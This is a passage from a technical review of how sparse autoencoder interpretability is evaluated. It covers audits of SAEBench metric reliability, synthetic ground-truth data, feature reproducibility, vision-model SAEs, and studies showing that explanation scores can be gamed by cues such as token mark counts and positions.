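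Šekrst and Geld accept these results but point out that the evidence came from steering, not from the reconstruction score. They are right about the score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that the training objective does not require faithful explanations. The remaining disagreement is about cases with no independent check. NLA explanations mention being tested more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, even when the model writes nothing about it. This could reflect a belief that the model is being tested, or only a representation of the exam-like format.

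Knowing what an SAE feature responds to likewise does not show how the model uses it. Che and Li's unknown-entity feature is identified well enough by its activity on names the model doesn't know, but their experiments swapping its natural values did not establish that the model uses it to decide when to decline to answer.

Two proposals from 2026 try to make explanations more accurate or easier to check. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses preference training to reduce false statements. Dingeto trained the model under study to keep chosen words readable by a simple probe, which can then check an explanation without relying on the reconstructor. In Pythia-160M, the probe separated true from false claims with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without this training. It can check only content chosen in advance.

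Šekrst and Geld suggest testing each claim about a state's role by editing the claim in the explanation, then reconstructing the vector from both the original and edited versions. If the two vectors are the same, the claim stays unverified. If they differ, researchers can steer the model with the difference and check whether its behavior changes as expected if the claim were true. But their own objection to the reward experiment also applies here. Steering with an edited explanation may work like giving the model a new instruction, in which case researchers would learn little from its response about the original state's role.

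## Tests of whether SAEBench's metrics are reliable, 2026

Researchers often choose between SAE designs based on small differences in SAEBench scores. In May 2026 David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of whether the scores can support such choices. The audit covers autointerp, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing. The newer version, sae-probes, became part of SAEBench after the original paper. It uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues instead of 5, and chooses each probe's settings by cross-validation, which tests candidates on held-out parts of the training data.

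Chanin repeated each evaluation on the same SAE, tracked the scores during SAE training, and compared them with ground truth on synthetic data. He left out the absorption metric, which diagnoses one specific fault, and the unlearning metric, which needs chat models.

### Repeating an evaluation

SAEBench evaluations involve random choices, such as which features to explain. Chanin ran each evaluation five times with different random seeds on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 features, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAE was the same each time, so any change in the score was noise. From the standard deviation $s$ he calculated how far apart two SAEs must score, if a researcher evaluates each of them once, for the difference to be significant at the 95% level:

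$$|\Delta|^* = t\,s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.78 \times 1.41 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The value of $t$ is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
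| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause score only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

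With one feature, sae-probes can detect differences almost nine times smaller than the older version. RAVEL's final score is also very steady, although the cause and isolation scores it averages are not. Their errors must nearly cancel, presumably because an edit that changes the targeted fact more often also disturbs the other facts more often.

Chanin treats 10 removed features as the standard setting for SCR and TPP, but SAEBench's main results use 20. With 20 removed, the SCR score was 0.263, and the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.03. The TPP score was 0.045, with a threshold of about 0.06, so noise alone could make the TPP scores of two SAEs like this one differ by more than 0.045.

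Averaging three runs per SAE would divide these thresholds by √3. The noise varied by up to about a factor of two between the four SAEs Chanin tested, which came from three families of language models. All the thresholds cover only noise from the evaluation, and retraining the same SAE from different random weights adds further noise.

### Scores during training

An SAE should improve as it trains, so a score that falls during training is suspect. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with either 50 or 100 active features per token, and evaluated them repeatedly over 1.5 billion training tokens.

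Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, autointerp and RAVEL's final score all improved. Whether SCR and TPP improved depended on how many features the test removed. With 10 features removed, TPP rose for all four SAEs, but SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. With 20, TPP fell for only one SAE, but SCR again fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by about 0.07 per billion tokens. With 50 or more, both scores fell for all four SAEs.

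A fall in the SCR score with longer training doesn't prove that the metric is faulty. If longer training spreads a concept over more features, as Karvonen and colleagues suspected larger dictionaries do, a lower score would be correct.

Chanin also tested SAEs that differ as little as the ones researchers usually compare. He trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested subsets, from one to four, each training step used. He trained each version three times from different random weights and evaluated nine snapshots of each run. This let him calculate how much of the variance in a score was due to the version:

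$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{version}}}{V_{\text{version}} + V_{\text{run}} + V_{\text{snapshot}}}$$

$V_{\text{version}}$ is the variance between the versions' average scores, $V_{\text{run}}$ is the variance between training runs of the same version, and $V_{\text{snapshot}}$ is the variance within a run. In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

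Only 7 of 34 scores exceeded 0.20. Four were basic statistics: squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions, and the share of features that aren't dead. The other three were RAVEL, sae-probes with one feature, and sae-probes with five. For the older sparse probing metric with one feature, the version accounted for 5% of the variance and the training run for 71%.

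The other 27 scores may still be sound, because the four versions may be equally good in some respects, in which case a metric should show no difference. Nine scores favoured a different version in each of the three runs, but Chanin calculates that random choices would do this 38% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34. On most of these metrics, a researcher who trained each version once and kept the highest scorer would still be choosing largely by luck. Rankings also differed between metrics, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.44 for the four BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs but only 0.08 for the four similar SAEs.

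### Artificial data with known features

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin needed SAEs whose true quality he could calculate. In February 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, had released artificial data for this purpose. They build each activation vector from a known dictionary:

$$a = \sum_i c_i\,d_i + b$$

The $d_i$ are 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space, the $c_i$ are the features' values, most of which are zero, and $b$ is a constant vector. On average, 34 features are on at a time. Earlier artificial data usually had few features or independent ones, but here some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them form 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be on only if its parent is on, and only one child of a parent can be on at a time. For example, "dog" and "bird" could be two children of "animal".

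The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because real SAEs are probably also smaller than the number of features in a language model. Two scores compare them with the truth. One is the matched cosine similarity, which the researchers call the mean correlation coefficient. A program pairs each decoder direction $w_j$ with a different true direction so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages over the $n$ pairs:

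$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has learned (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Both learned directions are closest to (0, 1), but each true direction can be paired with only one learned direction. The best pairing gives similarities of 0.6 and 1, which average to a score of 0.8. The other truth score, an F1 score, treats each SAE feature as a detector of its closest true feature and measures how reliably it activates when that feature is present and stays off otherwise.

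Matryoshka SAEs did best on both ground-truth scores despite poor reconstruction. Their F1 score peaked at about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. SAEs therefore do worse than probes even in data where every feature really is a direction, as they do in language models.

Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, gave the best reconstructions but had low truth scores. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. A stronger encoder can apparently exploit accidental overlaps between directions, which is another reason to use a simple encoder, as Bricken and colleagues did.

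Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on this data and got a different ranking. With 20 active features, the average similarity between true and learned directions was 0.64 for TopK, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka was also last with 100 active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hadn't tested TopK, and the two groups used different training settings and similarity measures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also modified the loss to reduce the number of dead features in Matryoshka SAEs, which could explain part of the difference. The ranking therefore depends on how researchers train and score the SAEs, even when the true features are known.

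### Comparing the metrics with the truth

For his audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data, using five designs and seven values of L0, and built artificial versions of three metrics. A probing task might ask whether true feature 1,347 is on, or whether either of two features is on. The combined tasks allow for human concepts that a model stores in parts, such as a letter L that can be uppercase or lowercase. These are the Spearman correlations between each metric and the matched cosine similarity:

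| Metric | Few features | More features | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single true features (1, 4 or 16 SAE features) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations (1, 4 or 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores agree fairly well with the ground truth, but they can't be used to distinguish between good SAEs. When probes used 16 features, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single true features, although the SAEs' matched cosine similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP scores with 10 features removed were unrelated to matched cosine similarity and had a correlation of −0.69 with the F1 score.

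SCR's correlation is positive when the test removes 10 or 20 features and negative when it removes 50 or more. Chanin also scored a perfect dictionary, which contained the 4,096 most common true directions and always had the correct values. With 10 features removed, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A likely reason is that the test removes a fixed number of features. Removing one or two from a perfect dictionary may be enough to erase the unwanted concept, and any further removals either do nothing or remove something useful. An SAE that spreads the concept over ten features would lose less. This would also explain why SCR increasingly favours worse SAEs as the number of removals grows.

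Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with the ground truth ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across three variants of the artificial data. This is weak evidence that the metric is unstable, because he trained only five SAEs per variant. With five SAEs, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.5.

Another test shows a weakness in the metrics that otherwise did well. Chanin took a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 features and shuffled its decoder directions, so that each feature turned on at the usual times but added another feature's vector. The scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp didn't change, because these metrics use only the feature values. SCR fell from 0.21 to 0, TPP from 0.05 to almost 0, and RAVEL from 0.70 to 0.29. Anyone who steers with a feature, or explains it from its decoder direction, needs evidence that the direction is right.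 Sae-probes may be the most reliable metric in SAEBench, but it doesn't provide that evidence.

Tests on artificial data can't establish whether the metrics are correct for language models, whose features may not all be single directions. Autointerp needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so Chanin couldn't compare either with ground truth. For these two, the audit shows that the scores are repeatable and improve with training, but not that they measure the right thing. The training tests also used only one layer of one language model.

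### The case for Matryoshka SAEs

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. Matryoshka SAEs had come first on five of SAEBench's eight metrics, including these two. Without them, Matryoshka SAEs still come first on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

The lead on absorption was large, and nothing in the audit counts against it, but the design is meant to reduce absorption. On RAVEL, even a lead of 0.01 would exceed the evaluation noise. On sparse probing, all the designs scored close together, and a single comparison with one feature needs a gap of 0.035 to exceed the noise. A lead that persists over several values of L0 is better evidence than a single comparison, but the design's advantage on sparse probing is small at best.

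Karvonen and colleagues based their broader claim, that Matryoshka SAEs are better at keeping concepts apart, on RAVEL, SCR and TPP. TPP adds little support because it is noisy with 20 features removed. SCR is stronger evidence, since a 30% margin on a score of 0.26 would be about 0.08, well above the noise, and SCR still correlated positively with the truth at this setting. But the SCR scores of BatchTopK SAEs fell during training, while the score of at least one Matryoshka SAE rose slightly. If that fall reflects a flaw in the metric, the flaw accounts for some of the Matryoshka lead.

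Karvonen and colleagues also concluded that broad concepts become harder to find in larger dictionaries. That conclusion now depends mainly on the absorption results. SynthSAEBench provides some independent support for Matryoshka SAEs, but two thirds of the benchmark's features belong to trees, the structure Matryoshka SAEs are designed for.

### Features that change between training runs

None of these metrics measures whether a second SAE, trained the same way, would learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that it would not learn most of them. Chanin reports that SAEs differing only in their random seed shared about 30% of their features.

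*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes two later findings that make this instability less alarming. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by the features are similar even between different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that do recur. Two SAEs may therefore find the same plane but describe it with different pairs of axes. Explanations of the individual axes would then be unstable even though the plane itself is a stable finding.

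In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues tested how feature recovery depends on the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. To compare features, they paired the encoder directions of the two SAEs, then separately paired the decoder directions. A feature has a consistent counterpart if both pairings choose the same partner. It counts as shared if, in addition, both cosine similarities are above 0.7. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

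| SAE | Training activations | Consistent counterpart | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction, sparse probing and TPP scores were close to their final values with far fewer than 500 million activations. Autointerp scores were sometimes higher with less data. Two SAEs can thus get nearly the same SAEBench scores while sharing few features.

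A feature and its consistent counterpart can have different meanings. One feature responded to medical topics, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code, with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. In another pair, with a similarity above 0.8, both features responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

The shared percentages may overstate reproducibility. In two of the three example pairs, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the two training runs had started from the same random weights. SAEs that start from different weights would probably share fewer features. But if two fully trained SAEs with different seeds share only 30%, more data alone can't be expected to bring the figure close to 100%.

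### Features that account for most of the activation

SAEBench's autointerp score gives every sampled feature the same weight, although some features are far more active than others. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) object to this as part of a broader argument that an SAE's features should serve as atomic units of explanation, matched one-to-one with concepts. They derive five requirements from this: no duplicate features, no missing concepts, no features with several meanings, no dead features, and few active features at a time.

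They measure a feature's dominance by its share of the total activation on an input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

If three features are active with values of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance, or share of the total, is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Across more than 600 SAEs, the ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation. A random sample of 1,000 features from a dictionary of 16,000 would contain, on average, fewer than one of those ten.

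Zhang and Wang divided each dictionary into quarters by average dominance. For features from each quarter, a language model read an explanation of the feature and ranked three excerpts, with low, medium and high activation, by how strongly they activated it. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. The model was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the others. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it did not appear for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. Features in the most dominant quarter also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature, where near-duplicates are features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7.

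One pair of near-duplicates came from a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M. One feature was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose", and they were rarely active together. Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activation made the word "aim" more likely. Explanations based on activating text would make the two features look unrelated. But it isn't obvious that they are duplicates, because "the" and possessives have related but different roles in a sentence.

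Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation. However, they measure only each feature's share of the SAE's activation, and a large activation doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the output. Their results are a good reason to report scores for dominant features separately, but they don't show that the features the model relies on most are the worst explained.

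### Vision models

People have already labelled many of the concepts that an SAE might find in images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used labelled photographs of birds and everyday scenes. They trained SAEs on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2, two models that turn an image into a vector. For each labelled attribute, they looked for up to three features that together are on for the images with that attribute, and calculated an F1 score for the match.

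A feature could match "spotted breast" only because it responds to the background in which spotted birds usually appear. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or a spotted breast, and filtered out failed edits. Their perturbation score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the features matched to the added attribute, counting on as 1 and off as 0, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. If the "spotted" features turn on in 40% of pairs and the "solid" features turn off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

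The perturbation score was near zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, and the matching score also dropped clearly. An older score, based on the similarity between images that activate a feature, barely changed. Another, which measures whether the SAE preserves which images are close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones.

The best dictionary size sometimes depended on which of the new scores was used. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the matching score improved up to 2,048 features, while the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes because larger dictionaries are more likely to contain a feature that fits the labels by chance. However, their method gives no credit for real concepts that nobody labelled, and larger dictionaries may contain more of those.

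A comparison of SAEs can also depend heavily on the model that produced the activations. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on five vision models using the same images. The choice of vision model explained more than 60% of the variance on five of seven metrics, and reconstruction error was the only metric on which the SAE's settings mattered most. SAE features from one model, a masked autoencoder, had no more spatial structure than chance, while those from the other four were strongly structured. SAEBench's rankings of SAE designs may likewise depend on its choice of language models.

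## Tests of whether explanation scores depend on the explanation, 2025 to 2026

SAEBench's autointerp average is repeatable, but a repeatable score may still depend on something other than the explanation, such as how the test texts were chosen or marked. Scoring without the explanation is one way to see what it contributes.

### Scoring a feature without an explanation

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, proposed two tests of interpretability that don't require explanations. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell text that activates it from text that doesn't, even if nobody can put the pattern into words.

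In intruder detection, a person or a language model sees five excerpts of 32 tokens and tries to pick out the intruder, which guessing achieves 20% of the time. Four excerpts activate the feature at a similar strength. The intruder activates other features but not this one. Brackets mark the active tokens in the four excerpts and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. For example, the four excerpts might contain "2 g of sand", "10 days since", "2000 kg of steel" and "10 tons of wheat", while the intruder is about walking a dog. It is easy to spot the intruder here without writing an explanation such as "units of measurement".

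For the conference version, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (2026), the researchers did the task themselves on 105 features of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the four excerpts came from the feature's strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with theirs. Claude was usually a little less accurate than the researchers, so it was probably not relying on patterns that people can't see. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, so the test needs a capable model.

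A variant of the task shows how a feature's meaning changes with the strength of its activation. All five excerpts activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth of the activation range. If a feature had one meaning and were either on or off, a reader could find that excerpt only by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among four very strong ones 51% of the time, but it found a very strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. A likely reason is that a strong example shows the pattern most clearly and so rarely looks like the odd one out.

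The other test, example embedding scoring, works like delphi's embedding score but compares excerpts with each other instead of with an explanation. It measures whether a new activating excerpt $q$ is closer to other activating excerpts $e_i^+$ than to non-activating ones $e_i^-$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i \cos(q, e_i^+) - \sum_i \cos(q, e_i^-)\right)$$

If the average similarities are 0.6 and 0.4, $\Delta$ is 0.2. The program does the reverse for a non-activating excerpt and computes an AUROC from the results. With a standard embedding model, the scores correlated at only 0.42 with the researchers' own accuracy. Fine-tuning the model raised this to 0.78. But the researchers fine-tuned it on features that had scored above 0.7 in both fuzzing and detection, so it may have learned to give higher scores to the kind of feature that does well on explanation-based scores. After fine-tuning,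 the correlation with fuzzing scores was even higher, at 0.87.

Intruder detection, which doesn't use an explanation, did not clearly bring scores closer to human judgement. In the 2025 version, which covered 56 features, a language model's intruder accuracy correlated at 0.84 with the human results, against 0.69 for fuzzing. With 105 features, the figures were 0.75 and 0.77. The correlation for detection scoring was much lower, at 0.48, perhaps because it doesn't mark the active tokens, which the human raters could see. Intruder detection is still useful for separating unclear features from bad explanations. If people can find the intruder but an explanation scores badly, the problem is probably in the explanation or the scorer.

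### Changing everything except the feature

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, kept the explanations but varied how they were produced and tested. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, with roughly 250 features in most experiments. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. They changed one part of the procedure at a time:

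| What changed | Versions |
|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile, C4 (web text), Wikipedia and GitHub code |
| Draw | Five random samples of 10 texts, each from a feature's 100 strongest |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini |
| Wording | The original explanation and three paraphrases |

For each change they calculated four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, which measures whether a feature's strongest activations all fit the explanation. They then measured how consistent each feature's scores were with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

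$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}}$$

$V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which researchers usually consider good. Below 0.5 is poor. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when a feature's own scores differ as much as those of unrelated features. These are the results for Pythia and Apertus, in that order:

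| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection was the steadiest score overall, although its reliability was also poor when the texts changed. Fuzzing had poor reliability in every row. A low ICC across corpora is not always a fault, because a feature may behave differently in computer code than in an encyclopedia. But van der Ben and colleagues also found instability between the Pile and C4, which are both general text.

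The design of the SAE (BatchTopK, Matryoshka or ReLU) accounted for an estimated 15% of the variance in detection scores on Apertus and at most 3% of the variance in scores in the seven other cases. The four parts of the procedure accounted for the rest.

Rankings of features were unstable as well. To compare two lists of top features, $A$ and $B$, the researchers divided the number of features on both lists by the number on either:

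$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Between draws, two top tens from the 240 features shared less than one feature on average. Their overlap was 0.8 to 1.0 times the value expected by chance for simulation and 1.0 to 2.1 times for detection. Chance overlap is about 0.021, while one shared feature gives an overlap of 1/19, or about 0.053, which is 2.5 times chance. When only the wording changed, the top tens for detection shared about nine features.

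The result for fuzzing may not apply to other pipelines. The average fuzzing score in this study was only about 0.51 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, while delphi's median scores were above 0.7. A test that barely works for any feature can't consistently separate good features from bad ones. Detection scores in the draw experiment also varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so many features probably tied and small changes could reorder them.

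The results for draws have a more serious problem, which is visible in the averages over all features:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

With so many features, random sampling alone should change the average simulation score by a few hundredths at most. Here the average changed by more than 0.6, and in nearly the same way for two unrelated language models. Purity shows the same pattern. Something in the procedure must have differed between draws for all features. For example, the random seed may have picked texts of the same rank for every feature. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how much simulation and purity scores vary between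 ordinary random draws. However, a shift common to all features would not change their ranking, so it doesn't explain why the top-ten lists overlapped so little.

### Why averages can be stable when features are not

When Chanin repeated SAEBench's autointerp evaluation on one SAE, the average score had a standard deviation of only 0.004. Scores for single features could still be unstable. Suppose two features score 0.9 and 0.5 on one run, then 0.5 and 0.9 on the next. The average is 0.7 both times, even though the features' ranking has reversed.

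SAEBench averages the scores of 1,000 features, which divides independent errors by √1,000, or about 32. A standard deviation of 0.004 in the average therefore corresponds to about 0.13 for a single feature, or nearly two of the 14 excerpts the judge sees. Some of that 0.13 reflects real differences between features, because each run can select different ones. Even so, one run estimates the average far more precisely than it estimates any one feature's score.

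Averaging removes only errors that differ from feature to feature. It would not have removed the shift in the table above, and it does not remove the effect of a corpus that suits one dictionary better than another.

Comparing a feature's explanations does not show whether its scores are stable. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced almost the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score stayed at 0.65. For one Apertus feature, the explanation was about headings on the Pile, physical properties on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia and assembly code on GitHub, yet the simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. Each explanation may have been right for its own corpus, but the similar scores could also come from the way the test is built.

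### Counting marks instead of reading

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026; October, revised December) tests directly whether explanation scores depend on the explanation. Chen wrote simple rules that use only how the test was constructed, not the explanation or the words of the text, and compared them with language models that had read both.

His main test used fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. In each run, a language model had judged 20 activating and 5 non-activating excerpts, all with marked tokens. The code places the marks in two different ways:

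- In an activating excerpt, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum.
- In a non-activating excerpt, it marks $n$ tokens, where $n$ is the average number of active tokens in the activating excerpts, rounded up.

Weakly active tokens count towards $n$ but get no mark themselves, so non-activating excerpts usually end up with more marks. Here is an invented example with three activating excerpts:

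| Excerpt | Activations above zero | Active tokens | Threshold | Marked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 2, 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 8, 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 9, 6, 2, 1 | 4 | 2.7 | 2 |

The average number of active tokens is 3, so every non-activating excerpt gets three marks, while the activating ones have one or two. Anyone who knows that $n$ is 3 can correctly answer "no" to excerpts with three marks and "yes" to the rest without knowing what the feature is about. Mark counts also separated the two groups in a real run for feature 24047, where all 20 activating excerpts had one mark and all 5 non-activating excerpts had two.

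The rule misclassifies an activating excerpt that has exactly $n$ marks. If this happens once in a run, the rule gets 19 of the 20 activating excerpts and all 5 others right. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two success rates, is then (0.95 + 1) / 2 = 0.975. Over 1,001 runs covering 500 features, the rule averaged 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, because the rule uses $n$, which the code computes from activations the models were not given. Chen therefore tried a rule that uses only the marks in a run and answers "no" for the excerpts with the most marks, which scored 0.905. He then fixed this rule before testing it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for Gemma 2 2B, the rule also scored higher, but the difference was too uncertain to show that it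 was better.

Neuronpedia stores the models' answers but not which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks. He then ran a fixed version of the site's scoring code on all 2,030 stored runs he used. The code produced the same marks as his reconstruction and put the excerpts in the same order as the stored data. Because that order depends partly on $n$, the matching order is good evidence that the mark counts are right, although nobody outside Neuronpedia can tell which version of the code the site was running.

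### Position and order

The GPT-2 excerpts contain another cue. Neuronpedia cuts each activating excerpt to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so 91% of them peak on the ninth token. The code marks that token in nearly every activating excerpt. It almost never marks the ninth token in non-activating excerpts, because it resets its random seed and keeps choosing the same positions. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked scored 0.979. If the code chose positions at random, the rule would score 0.880.

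The same cue affects simulation. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. In the Gemma runs, where excerpts are longer and peaks can be anywhere, the same prediction scored 0.003.

Delphi stopped centring excerpts by default after Neuronpedia copied its code, but it always marks the same position in non-activating excerpts, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. SAEBench's autointerp metric doesn't have this problem because it shows the judge no marks. Chen did not test intruder detection, but the intruders in that task also have randomly placed marks, so a judge could sometimes identify them because their marks look scattered.

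Chen also reanalysed 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI explained in 2023. OpenAI scored these on a mix of strongly activating and random excerpts, so a scorer can do fairly well by recognising which excerpts are which, even if it can't tell which tokens in them activate the neuron. The correlation $r$ between true and predicted activations splits into two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-s)(1-\hat{s})}\;r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{s\,\hat{s}}\;r_{\text{between}}$$

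Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between true and predicted activations within excerpts, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between their excerpt averages. The share of variance between excerpts is $s$ for the true activations and $\hat{s}$ for the predictions. Predicting each excerpt's true average for every token in it makes $r_{\text{between}}$ and $\hat{s}$ equal to 1, so the first term drops out and the score is $\sqrt{s}$. For these neurons $\sqrt{s}$ averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160.

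No real scorer knows the true averages, but a much cruder rule also did better than GPT-4. OpenAI's files list the five strongest excerpts first, and the rule predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 for all others. It scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 didn't see this order, so it couldn't have used the same rule. An explanation deserves some credit for identifying the right kind of text, but a single correlation doesn't show whether it also helped to find the right tokens.

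### Shuffled explanations

If a rule that ignores the explanation scores well, a high score is possible without reading the explanation, though this doesn't show that language models get their scores that way. A more direct check is to give the scorer another feature's explanation. If the score stays the same, it didn't depend on which explanation the scorer was given.

Chen built new test data for this from ordinary web text, with the activation peak at a random position in each excerpt. His main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. These are his results with real and shuffled explanations:

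| Scorer and test | Real | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, simulation, 49 features on the new excerpts | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simulation, same excerpts | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Jev, simulation, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| Jev, detection, 50 features on Neuronpedia's excerpts | 0.803 | 0.504 |

The first three rows are correlations, so a useless explanation should score about 0. In the last row, guessing scores 0.5. In every row, using the wrong explanation removed nearly all of the score above guessing.

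Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule that doesn't use the explanation, and the score with a shuffled explanation does not. The first condition seems too strict. A scorer that gets 0.84 with the right explanation and 0.50 with the wrong one is clearly using the explanation, even if counting marks would have scored 0.97. Passing the shuffled control also doesn't show that an explanation is precise. For the "Hello Tom" feature, the overly broad explanation "the word 'Tom'" would easily beat an unrelated one.

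### Whether the cues distort published results

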